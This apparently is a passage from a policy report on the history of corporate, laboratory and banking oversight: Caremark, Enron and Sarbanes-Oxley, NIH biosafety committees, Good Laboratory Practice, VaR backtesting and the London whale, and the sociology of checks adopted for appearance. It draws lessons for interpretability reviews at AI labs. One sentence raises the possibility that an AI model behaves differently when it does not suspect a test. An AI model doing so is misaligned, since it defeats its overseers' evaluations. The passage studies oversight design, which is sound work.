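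### Directors must have a way to hear bad news

The guidelines soon affected what judges expected of directors. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 1995 and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued its directors for failing to prevent the misconduct.

Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, had been lenient in such cases. Its Supreme Court held in 1963 that directors need not set up a system to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Chancellor William Allen took a broader view in the 1996 Caremark case, writing that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting to them on its compliance with the law. He cited the sentencing guidelines as one reason, since a sensible director would take their large discounts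 into account.

The duty is easy to meet, because directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Allen approved a settlement in which Caremark's directors paid nothing. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his standard in 2006.

A board can largely protect itself by receiving regular reports and keeping minutes of its discussions, whether or not the reports are any good. Defenders of this standard can fairly say that a stricter duty would make judges second-guess ordinary business decisions and frighten capable people away from boards. The directors of an AI lab could be protected in much the same way if they received an interpretability review for every release, even if they never asked what the reviewers had been unable to check.

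### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, had an audit committee, a compliance code and a leading audit firm. It used partnerships run by its chief financial officer to keep debts and losses off its balance sheet. In November 2001, it corrected more than four years of accounts, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, around $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. A partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from dealing with the client.

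Enron's fees were a small part of Andersen's worldwide income, so in theory fear of losing its reputation should have kept the firm honest. But the fees were very important to the Houston partners who managed the account and dealt with Enron every day.

Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

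The law had required auditors to be independent since the 1930s, but the rules dealt mainly with things such as owning a client's shares or serving as its director. In 2000, the SEC tried to ban much of the consulting that audit firms sold to audit clients. After the firms lobbied against the plan, the SEC settled for narrower limits and required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Those disclosures later showed how much Enron had been paying Andersen.

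The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law only after a second scandal followed Enron. In June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. Andersen was its external auditor, as it had been Enron's, but WorldCom's own internal auditors had found the fraud and taken it to the board's audit committee. President Bush signed the act about a month after WorldCom's admission.

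### Executives sign, and a public body inspects the auditors

Under the Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over disclosure. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can get up to 20 years in prison. Many executives responded by having managers below them sign similar statements about their own parts of the business, which gave those managers a reason to check the information they supplied.

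Signing a certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

The Act also barred audit firms from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, design of financial computer systems and internal audit. It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. It also required a committee of independent directors, instead of management, to hire and pay the auditor, much as the SEC had wanted in 1940.

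Critics of the ban on consulting argued that an audit firm learns useful things about a client by doing other work for it. *Accounting theory* does not settle whether they were right.

The model in *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?* implies that a general ban on auditors providing nonaudit services can raise or lower audit quality. The case for the ban rests more on the conflict of interest that Andersen's fees had shown.

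Auditors of public companies also came under a public overseer for the first time, because Congress no longer trusted the profession to regulate itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects their work and sets their standards. By comparison, the main checks on an outside evaluator hired by an AI lab are its client and its own reputation.

### Why the first control audits cost so much

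Section 404 of the Act required the reports that the SEC had given up on in 1980. Managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and the external auditor must report on them too. The new Board explained how auditors should do this in Auditing Standard No. 2, which larger companies and their auditors first applied at the end of 2004.

Auditors had to give one opinion on whether management's assessment was fair and another on whether the controls worked. Each year, they had to trace at least one transaction of every major type from start to finish. They also had to gather most of the important evidence themselves and could make little use of the previous year's results. Managers had no detailed guidance of their own, so many worked from the auditors' standard and documented large numbers of minor controls.

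Auditors also had reason to do more than the standard required, because Andersen had just collapsed, inspectors were about to read their files, and clients were paying for the work. Total audit fees at public companies rose by nearly $4 billion, or about 70%, between 2003 and 2004. According to *Audit costs, material weaknesses under SOX Section 404*, fees rose most in a company's first year under the rule and did not fall much afterwards. Palmrose (2010) recalls that even the President and Congress were asking the SEC to fix the problem.

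In 2007 the Board replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which required auditors to start from the accounts, work out where a serious error could plausibly arise, and concentrate on the controls that would prevent or catch it. The new standard dropped the separate opinion on management's assessment. Auditors could rely more on earlier years' audits and on competent work by the company's own staff, and could do less work at small, simple companies. The SEC issued its own guidance for managers.

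The savings seem to have been modest at first. Among companies that had recently grown large enough for the rule to apply, the control audit accounted for a median of 42% of audit fees in 2006 and 37% in 2007, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But auditors needed time to change their routines, so one year is a short test.

### Costs and benefits

Most companies came under the Act at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Section 404 from other changes after Enron. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the fact that American companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay compliance. Companies just above and just below that line should be similar in most respects other than whether they had to comply, so differences between them are more likely to be effects of Section 404. Iliev also used a delay in the auditor's report for foreign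 companies below $700 million.

Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, meaning they were slower to count uncertain profits, as the rule's supporters had hoped. But compliance was also costly, and Iliev concluded that, on balance, it reduced the market value of small companies.

That is good evidence about companies near the line but weaker evidence about large ones, which can spread the fixed costs over much more business. Some companies also seem to have deliberately stayed below $75 million by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. Staying small in this way adds a cost that a comparison of audit fees would miss, and it makes companies on the two sides of the line less alike. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies, nearly 6,000 of them, from the auditor's report. Together they made up only about 6% of the value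 of American shares.

Defenders of the Act can point out that its costs are much easier to count than its benefits, because fees appear in annual reports but nobody can list the frauds that controls prevented. Roughly one in six companies in the first round reported a serious weakness in their controls, which gave investors information that companies had previously kept to themselves. As with the 1934 mandate, comparing companies with each other would miss any gain in confidence across the whole market. That gap in the evidence also lets critics doubt that the wider benefits were large.

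Some of the costs fell on organisations the law did not cover. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) studied private companies and nonprofits, which use many of the same accountants as public companies. Section 404 created a lot of new work in 2004, and accounting firms could not train people quickly enough to do it.

Private companies did not have to get an accountant's report, and the share giving their banks accounts with one fell by 6.3 percentage points between 2003 and 2005, or about 12% of the earlier level. Most of the decline was in services less extensive and cheaper than a full audit. These borrowers instead gave the banks tax returns or accounts they had prepared themselves.

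Nonprofits that spend large federal grants could not skip the audit, so they paid higher fees. Duguay and colleagues compared nonprofits whose auditors had begun to report on public companies' controls with those whose auditors had not. Fees in the two groups had moved in parallel before Section 404. Afterwards, fees in the first group rose by an extra 5.4%, making its total increase about twice that of the other group. Nonprofits in the first group also became more than twice as likely to change auditors.

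The pattern of the effect among nonprofits in the first group fits a shortage of accountants much better than it fits nonprofits asking their auditors for more work. Duguay and colleagues compared organisations by when their financial year ended. The effect was strongest for those with a December year-end, whose audits fall in the accountants' busiest months, and this difference shrank over the following years as more accountants entered the field.

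A mandate for interpretability reviews could cause the same kind of shortage. The leading AI labs would probably hire most of the few people able to do the work, leaving smaller developers and university groups to pay more or go without.

Over a longer period, nonprofits moved away from auditors that specialised in public companies. If the pattern of 2000 had held, these auditors would have had 16.4% of the nonprofit market in 2013, but they had only 6.1%. The number of auditors with at least five of the nonprofits as clients rose from 54 to 68, and the market became less than half as concentrated as before. Nonprofits ended up with more auditors to choose from, but this took several years, during which some had paid the higher fees.

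## Research laboratories and banks accept internal review, 1975–2012

Between 1975 and 2012, molecular biologists, toxicologists and the analysts who build risk models for banks all had to accept regular review of their work, mostly by colleagues in the same institution. An outside accountant can check a company's books because bookkeeping is much the same everywhere, but specialised technical work is harder to check because the few people who understand it are often the ones doing it.

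### Biologists review each other's experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Scientists at a conference in 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of this recombinant DNA. In July 1974, a committee of the Academy called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments.

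In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the paused work on recombinant DNA could resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas on 23 June 1976.

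Each institution had to set up a committee, later known as an institutional biosafety committee. A biologist who wanted to put a mouse gene into bacteria would look up that type of experiment in the guidelines, find the required safeguards and send the plan to the committee. The committee checked that the biologist had classified the experiment correctly and that the laboratory was suitable. Riskier or unfamiliar experiments also went to NIH, which took advice from a national committee of scientists and laypeople. At first the guidelines banned some work, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

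NIH enforced the guidelines, which were not law, through its grants. Scientists funded elsewhere did not have to follow them at first, although other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for any such research. One careless professor could then put a whole university's grants at risk, which gave colleagues a reason to take the committee seriously. NIH used its power over grants against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost federal grants because he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

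NIH could not enforce its guidelines on companies that did not want its grants. Members of Congress proposed extending the guidelines to industry, but Congress did not pass a national law, and only some states and cities regulated the work. Many companies nevertheless sent NIH details of their experiments and asked for approval. They probably wanted to reassure neighbours and investors, and to weaken the case for a law. Nobody knows what share of the industry complied, because there is no count of the companies that did the same work without telling NIH.

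NIH made a major revision to the guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. In January 1980, it lowered the physical safeguards required for some experiments with one weakened strain of bacteria, which about 80% of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many researchers running these experiments no longer had to give NIH the details and only had to notify their local committee.

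By then the feared epidemics had not happened, and biologists had learned more about how poorly the strain survived outside the laboratory. Many of the people advising NIH to relax the rules also worked in the field and stood to benefit. American universities still run the committees, though most of the original fear has gone, and the lighter workload may have helped to keep them tolerable.

### Fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

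Toxicologists did not ask for review. Companies that want to sell a drug or pesticide must give regulators evidence from animal studies, which they often pay contract laboratories to do. In the early 1970s the largest of these laboratories in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test, in Illinois. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories.

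Many of the results were worthless. Wild rats got into the rooms and mixed with the laboratory animals. Rats died and rotted in their cages, and staff replaced them with live ones without recording it. An assistant toxicologist later testified that he had watched a manager make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. In 1975 the chemical company Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer, objected to a draft that described one of its products as "slightly tumorigenic". The laboratory's president changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

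In 1976 an inspector from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, obtained the raw data from one laboratory study. An unfamiliar abbreviation, TBD/TDA, appeared throughout the data, and he eventually learned that it meant "too badly decomposed". In 1983 a court convicted three of the laboratory's former managers of fraud.

According to the FDA, inspections in the 1970s also found poor work in other safety studies. The agency responded with a rule called Good Laboratory Practice, which it issued in December 1978 and which took effect in June 1979. The rule covers laboratory studies of a product's safety that support an application to the FDA, but not early exploratory research.

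### The quality assurance unit

Every laboratory that does such studies must have a quality assurance unit. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* reproduces the rule as later amended. At the start of a two-year study on rats, for example, the unit adds the study to a master schedule and files a copy of its protocol, the written plan. During the study, someone from the unit visits, perhaps to watch technicians weigh the animals, and signs a record of the date, any problems and what staff did about them. The unit must immediately tell the study's director and the laboratory's management about any problem that could spoil the study. At the end, the unit compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement listing when it inspected and when it reported its findings.

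An honest unit would probably have caught the invented body weights, because it would have found no worksheets behind them. Its members must be entirely separate from the staff of the study they inspect. The wording requires this separation for "any given study", so a small laboratory could presumably let scientists inspect studies they have no part in.

FDA inspectors can see the unit's procedures, the dates of its inspections and the names of those who carried them out, but they have no routine right to its findings. This limit protects candour, since staff would write down fewer problems if every note went to the regulator. A laboratory can refuse an FDA inspection, but the agency will then not count the study in support of a product. The applicant must still submit any results the law requires, so a company can't hide an unwelcome study by refusing an inspection.

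The quality assurance unit's main weakness is that it reports to management. At Industrial Bio-Test, managers took part in the fraud, as the president of McKesson & Robbins had at his company, and an internal unit might have achieved little without government inspectors to back it up. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, points to a further fraud at Craven Labs in the 1990s and argues that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. That is correct, but the unit's job is only to check that a study followed its plan and that the report matches the data. It leaves others to judge the plan itself. The criticism applies more strongly to regulators who treat compliance as proof of good science.

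The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) also lightened the rule by cutting paperwork and changing provisions, including those on quality assurance. Under the amended rule, the quality assurance unit must inspect each study at intervals "adequate to assure the integrity of the study", and the laboratory largely decides which intervals are adequate.

Internal auditors at an AI lab could do a similar job even while researchers disagree about which interpretability methods are reliable, because checking that reviewers followed their written method takes less specialised knowledge than doing the review.

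### Value at risk spreads from one bank

Internal review came to banks through a single measure of risk. In the late 1980s J.P. Morgan traded currencies, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) in many markets. Each trading desk measured risk in its own way, and nobody could add the measures together. The chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page report every afternoon on how much the whole bank might lose over the next day.

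The bank's analysts used a measure called value at risk (VaR), the loss that a set of investments should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not show whether the loss on that day would be $11 million or $1 billion.

One common way to calculate VaR uses past price changes. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and average about zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. A portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $4.3 million therefore has a VaR of about $10 million. Real markets have more extreme days than the bell curve predicts, so this estimate can be too low.

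In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics, along with regularly updated market data, both free of charge. The method gives more weight to recent days. It estimates the variance of an asset's daily returns (the square of their standard deviation) by adding 94% of the previous estimate to 6% of the latest return squared. If the old standard deviation was 1% and the price then falls by 3% in a day, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, so the estimated standard deviation rises to about 1.22%.

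The free data saved other banks much of the cost of building such a system and gave software companies and clients a common vocabulary. J.P. Morgan probably also benefited from its method becoming the usual one while regulators were deciding how to measure banks' risk. It had already been calculating the measure for years, though no law required it, because its managers wanted to know how much risk the bank was taking.

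### The Basel backtest

Banks must fund part of their business with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. In 1996 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from leading economies, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover losses from falls in market prices. A bank would need capital of at least three times its average VaR, measured over ten days at 99%. Each dollar cut from reported VaR would free at least three dollars of capital, so regulators needed a way to catch models that understated risk.

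Supervisors chose a method that many banks already used, comparing VaR with the trading results that followed. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure. Every quarter, the bank counts how many of the last 250 or so trading days were exceptions, meaning days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR for that day. An accurate model at the 99% level should produce 2.5 exceptions on average (1% of 250). The count varies widely by chance, though. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance (0.99 to the power of 250) of producing no exceptions and about a one in nine chance of producing five or more.

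The table compares what happens to a bank with an average ten-day VaR of $100 million when its model is accurate and when its VaR covers only 97% of days.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required | Chance of at least this many, accurate model | Chance of at least this many, 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million | 24.2% | 94.3% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million | 10.8% | 87.2% |
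| 10 | Red | 4.00 | $400 million | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off works. A limit of five exceptions would fail many accurate models, and a limit of ten would let through more than three quarters of the 97% models. In the yellow zone, from five to nine exceptions, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and supervisors can forbid the use of a seriously faulty model.

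The Committee aimed to raise the multiplier enough to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers losses on only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the loss at 99% is about 1.14 times the loss at 98%, so the multiplier rises from 3 to roughly 3.4.

This removes most of the gain from a modest understatement. On a bell curve, a 97% model's VaR is about 19% too low, so the bank in the table would report $81 million. Seven exceptions, a typical number for such a model, raise the multiplier to 3.65 and the requirement to about $296 million, compared with $300 million for an accurate model with up to four exceptions. But the bank saves capital as soon as it adopts the lower figure, and the exceptions may take a year to build up.

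Banks and regulators also had to agree on what counts as a loss. Fees from customers can hide trading losses that the model should have predicted, and trades during the day can cause losses that the model does not cover. The Committee urged banks to run the test both on actual results and on what they would have earned if they had left the previous evening's investments unchanged. It accepted that the industry had not settled on one method, but preferred an imperfect test with clear consequences to relying on judgment alone. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still includes backtesting and now also applies it to individual trading desks.

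### Independent validation

Most bank models can't be tested with a daily count like this. A model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a 20-year loan, for example, takes years to prove wrong. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main US bank regulators, issued broader guidance, known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates for lending, pricing or measuring risk.

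The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) relies on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Validators should generally have no role in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing if someone independent reviews it critically. The validators examine the theory and data behind the model, check over time that staff use it as intended, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes.

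If validators find serious faults in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under tight limits, until it has fixed them. The bank should review each model at least once a year and validate any important change. The regulators suggested judging the validators' influence partly by whether the bank had changed models because of their work. A recorded delay to an AI release would be similar evidence of internal reviewers' influence.

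The regulators also said that a model's users can't do this job, because traders and lenders may object when a model makes their results look worse but are less likely to question one that makes them look better.

### J.P. Morgan's losses in 2012

Nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase, whose predecessor had popularised VaR, gave an example of this. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare money, and the office's London traders had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, which change in value as companies look more or less likely to repay their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

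In January the unit was over its VaR limit. Its analysts concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and at the end of the month the bank switched to a new one. A Senate subcommittee later investigated. According to a passage from its report in Common Dreams (2013), the new model was "hurriedly adopted" while the unit was in breach, and traders and risk staff attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower them.

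In April, using the new model, the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the unit. In May, after returning to the earlier model, it corrected the figure to $129 million. The bank's own inquiry found that its model reviewers had approved the new model under pressure to hurry, and that staff copied data by hand into the spreadsheets it ran on. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

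The unit had limits on several risk measures, including VaR, and broke them 330 times in four months, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013). The bank often ignored the breach or raised the limit. Managers as senior as the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved the changes to how it measured risk. The OCC received reports of the breaches, but its officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they thought riskier.

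Besides the limits, staff had another reason to want lower figures. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* links the model changes to the bank's efforts to reduce the capital it had to hold. The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious, and banks also change models for ordinary reasons. A news story reposted by Better Markets reported in 2013 that the bank had moved to at least its fourth VaR model for the position since January 2012, this time to match similar products elsewhere in the bank, and that average VaR had barely changed. The January 2012 change is more suspicious because of its timing and because nobody would have had the same reason to rush through a model that raised the figure.

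Backtesting could not have given much warning. By the end of April, the bank had only about 60 trading days of results for the new model, too few to distinguish a bad model from bad luck unless exceptions were frequent. The bank had independent reviewers who were supposed to catch the problem earlier, but they did not stop the model's use.

### Regulators withdraw SR 11-7

American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor handling of models leads a bank to break the law or behave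 unsafely.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers should still be independent enough to be objective, but the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on how the bank arranges its departments. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the 2011 guidance also treated independence as a means to good incentives. The new version gives banks more freedom over when to validate, and a bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, provided that it considers extra controls. Large banks now have 15 years of practice, with staff and written methods, but face less pressure from supervisors to maintain them. If they cut back their validation teams over the next few years, that pressure was probably a major reason the practice had lasted.

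The Federal Reserve's version lists "interpretability measures" among the ways to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate directly, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators called these too new and fast-changing, and planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

### What outsiders could withhold

Biologists, toxicologists and bank analysts mostly had insiders review their work, but outsiders controlled something their institutions needed. NIH could withhold grants, the FDA could refuse to count a study, and bank regulators could demand more capital. An AI lab that needs neither a public grant nor a licence to release a model is in much the same position as the biotechnology companies of the 1970s. It may well volunteer for review, but outsiders have less to withhold if it stops doing so.

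All of these regulators acted before they had a perfect method. NIH began when the danger was largely guesswork, then revised its guidelines every few months. The FDA could write a lasting rule more easily because keeping honest records was already a familiar skill. The Basle Committee acted only 15 months after RiskMetrics came out, when banks still ran backtests in different ways. It set numerical penalties but left supervisors some discretion. Interpretability methods are still changing quickly, so a rule requiring a particular technique could soon be out of date unless someone was responsible for revising it.

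It became harder to keep reviews honest once money depended on the results. Weatherstone had wanted an accurate VaR because he would use it to run the bank, but by 2012 a lower VaR also kept traders within their limits and reduced the capital the bank had to hold. Monsanto stood to lose sales if a laboratory reported that its product caused tumors. The economist Charles Goodhart had described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

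Removing the consequences of a review would remove the temptation, but also much of the reason for having one. A more practical safeguard, found in the 2011 guidance, is to run the old and new versions of a model side by side and compare both with actual results before switching. An AI lab that wanted to change its interpretability method shortly before a release could likewise apply the old and new methods to the same model and give both sets of results to whoever decides on the release.

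## Studies find checks adopted for appearance, 1977–2010

JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers and risk limits did not prevent its London traders' losses in 2012. Since the 1970s, sociologists had been studying why organisations keep procedures that hardly affect the work, and why organisations in the same field tend to have the same ones.

### Rules on paper and work in practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, meaning the departments, job titles, policies and programmes it has on paper. They argued that organisations build this structure both to coordinate the work, as most scholars assumed, and to look competent and responsible to funders, regulators, courts and others whose support they need. A factory, for example, may open a safety department partly because it would seem negligent without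 one after an accident. They called the beliefs behind such structures myths, meaning beliefs that may be true but that people accept without checking whether the structure works.

Appearances matter more when outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker's procedures have to produce good cars. Parents and governments have more trouble telling how much a school has taught, so they look for certified teachers and an approved curriculum, and a school with both can survive without teaching very well.

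Standard rules don't suit every case, though. Suppose a required maths course is too hard for one class. If the head teacher enforces it strictly and publishes the results, the pupils learn little and the school's failure is on record. If the head keeps the course on the timetable but lets the teacher teach something easier, the pupils learn more and the school keeps its approval. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between official rules and actual practice decoupling, and they expected it wherever an organisation's survival depends on approval. They also expected such organisations to keep inspections few and ceremonial, since a thorough one would expose the gap.

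Decoupling doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run largely on good faith, and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. But outsiders can't tell a school with such staff from one where the teacher has given up.

If Meyer and Rowan were right, organisations in the same industry should look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. Their article gives examples of this but doesn't test it. Customers can judge some qualities of an AI model, as they can with a car, but not others, as with schooling. They soon find out whether a model writes working code, but they can't see whether it would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test. Interpretability reviews deal with the part that customers can't judge, which makes them easy to decouple from a lab's actual work.

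### How organisations come to look alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations grow more similar even as each tries to improve itself. They described three processes, which they called coercive (legal compulsion and demands from powerful funders), mimetic (imitation) and normative (professional norms). The table gives predictions based on each process, and on private benefit for comparison.

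| Pressure | When it should be strongest | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Organisations depend on the same regulator or funder | Adoption soon after the demand, whatever each organisation needs |
| Imitation | Goals are vague and nobody is sure which methods work | Organisations copying prominent peers, with few changes |
| Professional norms | Staff share the same training and associations | Adoption in the form that the profession teaches |
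| Private benefit | The check solves a costly problem | The organisations with the worst problem adopting first and adapting the check to it |

These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. A hospital that adopts a method after ten others may be following a fashion, or it may have waited to see whether the method worked. The number of adopters rises over time in either case, so researchers also need to know whether the adopters were the organisations that most needed the method, and whether they adjusted it to their own problems.

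### Cities and hospitals

*Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) examines whether need explained the spread of civil-service rules among 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. Reformers wanted these rules so that cities would hire staff by examination instead of giving jobs to political supporters. Cities adopted them quickly where the state required it and gradually elsewhere. Where the state did not require them, a city's characteristics, such as the size of its immigrant population, helped to predict adoption in the early years but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the rules had become something a proper city was supposed to have.

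Alternatively, the cities with the greatest need may have adopted the rules first, leaving the remaining cities too similar for their characteristics to predict much. The study also recorded whether a city had the rules, which doesn't show that its mayor stopped giving jobs to friends.

In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archives to study how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a method in which staff measure errors and delays, trace the causes and change how they work. Early adopters customised the method to become more efficient. For example, a hospital where test results arrived late might use only the parts that reduced those delays. Later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

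Hospitals also seem to have used their contacts with each other differently over time, at first to learn what might suit their own problems and later to learn what everyone else was doing. The late adopters may have been less well-run hospitals that would have gained little from any version of the method, so copying may not fully explain the difference between early and late adopters. Still, the hospital findings fit imitation better than the findings on cities do, because they cover what organisations did with the method as well as when they adopted it.

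A standard version lets outsiders compare hospitals that all report the same things, and newcomers don't have to design their own method. An AI lab that copied another lab's interpretability review would get these benefits, but it might also be checking itself for the other lab's problems instead of its own.

### Employers help to define compliance

A legal requirement doesn't necessarily prevent decoupling. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, surveyed 346 organisations about when they had created anti-discrimination offices and rules. She argued that because the law was vague and weakly enforced, employers created visible structures to show good faith, and that those structures then influenced what the law meant.

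Grievance procedures, which let employees complain inside the company, are an example. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces their history. Personnel specialists told employers that a procedure would protect them in court, although there was little evidence at the time that it would. Employers took the advice, the procedures became common, and judges increasingly treated them as a sign of fair treatment. By 1998, the advice had become correct, partly because so many employers had followed it. That year, the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, for example by having a complaint procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it.

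Judges could reasonably answer that a grievance procedure often does help, and that employers would have no reason to have one if courts ignored it. That is fair as long as judges ask whether employees can use the procedure safely and whether complaints lead to anything. Otherwise, the companies subject to a vague law may end up deciding what it requires, or even whom it covers. For example, employers could largely decide for themselves whether New York City's law on auditing hiring software applied to them.

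Structures built for appearance can also do some good. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to find out which programmes led to more women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had little effect. Making a committee or staff member responsible for progress had the largest effect, and training and evaluations worked better where someone had that responsibility. Employers chose their own programmes, so those that appointed someone may have been more serious from the start. Still, the result supports treating an assigned owner as one sign of a standard practice.

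### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best-studied case of companies promising to check themselves. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The American industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, according to Lenox's *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). Its members had to adopt the programme's principles and codes on pollution, accidents and openness with neighbours.

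Trade associations don't usually want to police the companies that fund them. According to Nash, who compared several associations' environmental codes, associations do so only in industries that the public and government think unsafe or unable to control themselves. In those industries, one company's accident damages the others, so they all have a reason to want higher standards.

But each company would still prefer the others to pay for them. Lenox discusses three resulting difficulties. The worst polluters may be the keenest to join, because they have the most to gain from looking respectable (adverse selection). A member may relax after joining, because outsiders can't see how hard it is trying (moral hazard). A company that does nothing still benefits when the industry's reputation improves (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council,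 had already identified collective action problems of this kind in Responsible Care.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox checked what members did, using the emissions that more than 3,000 American chemical plants had reported to a federal register between 1987 and 1996. Because larger plants naturally emit more, they compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and type. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

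Members polluted more than comparable companies before the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. During the years studied, the association did not punish members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The industry as a whole was getting cleaner. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production. Members might have improved more slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as older plants that were costly to change.

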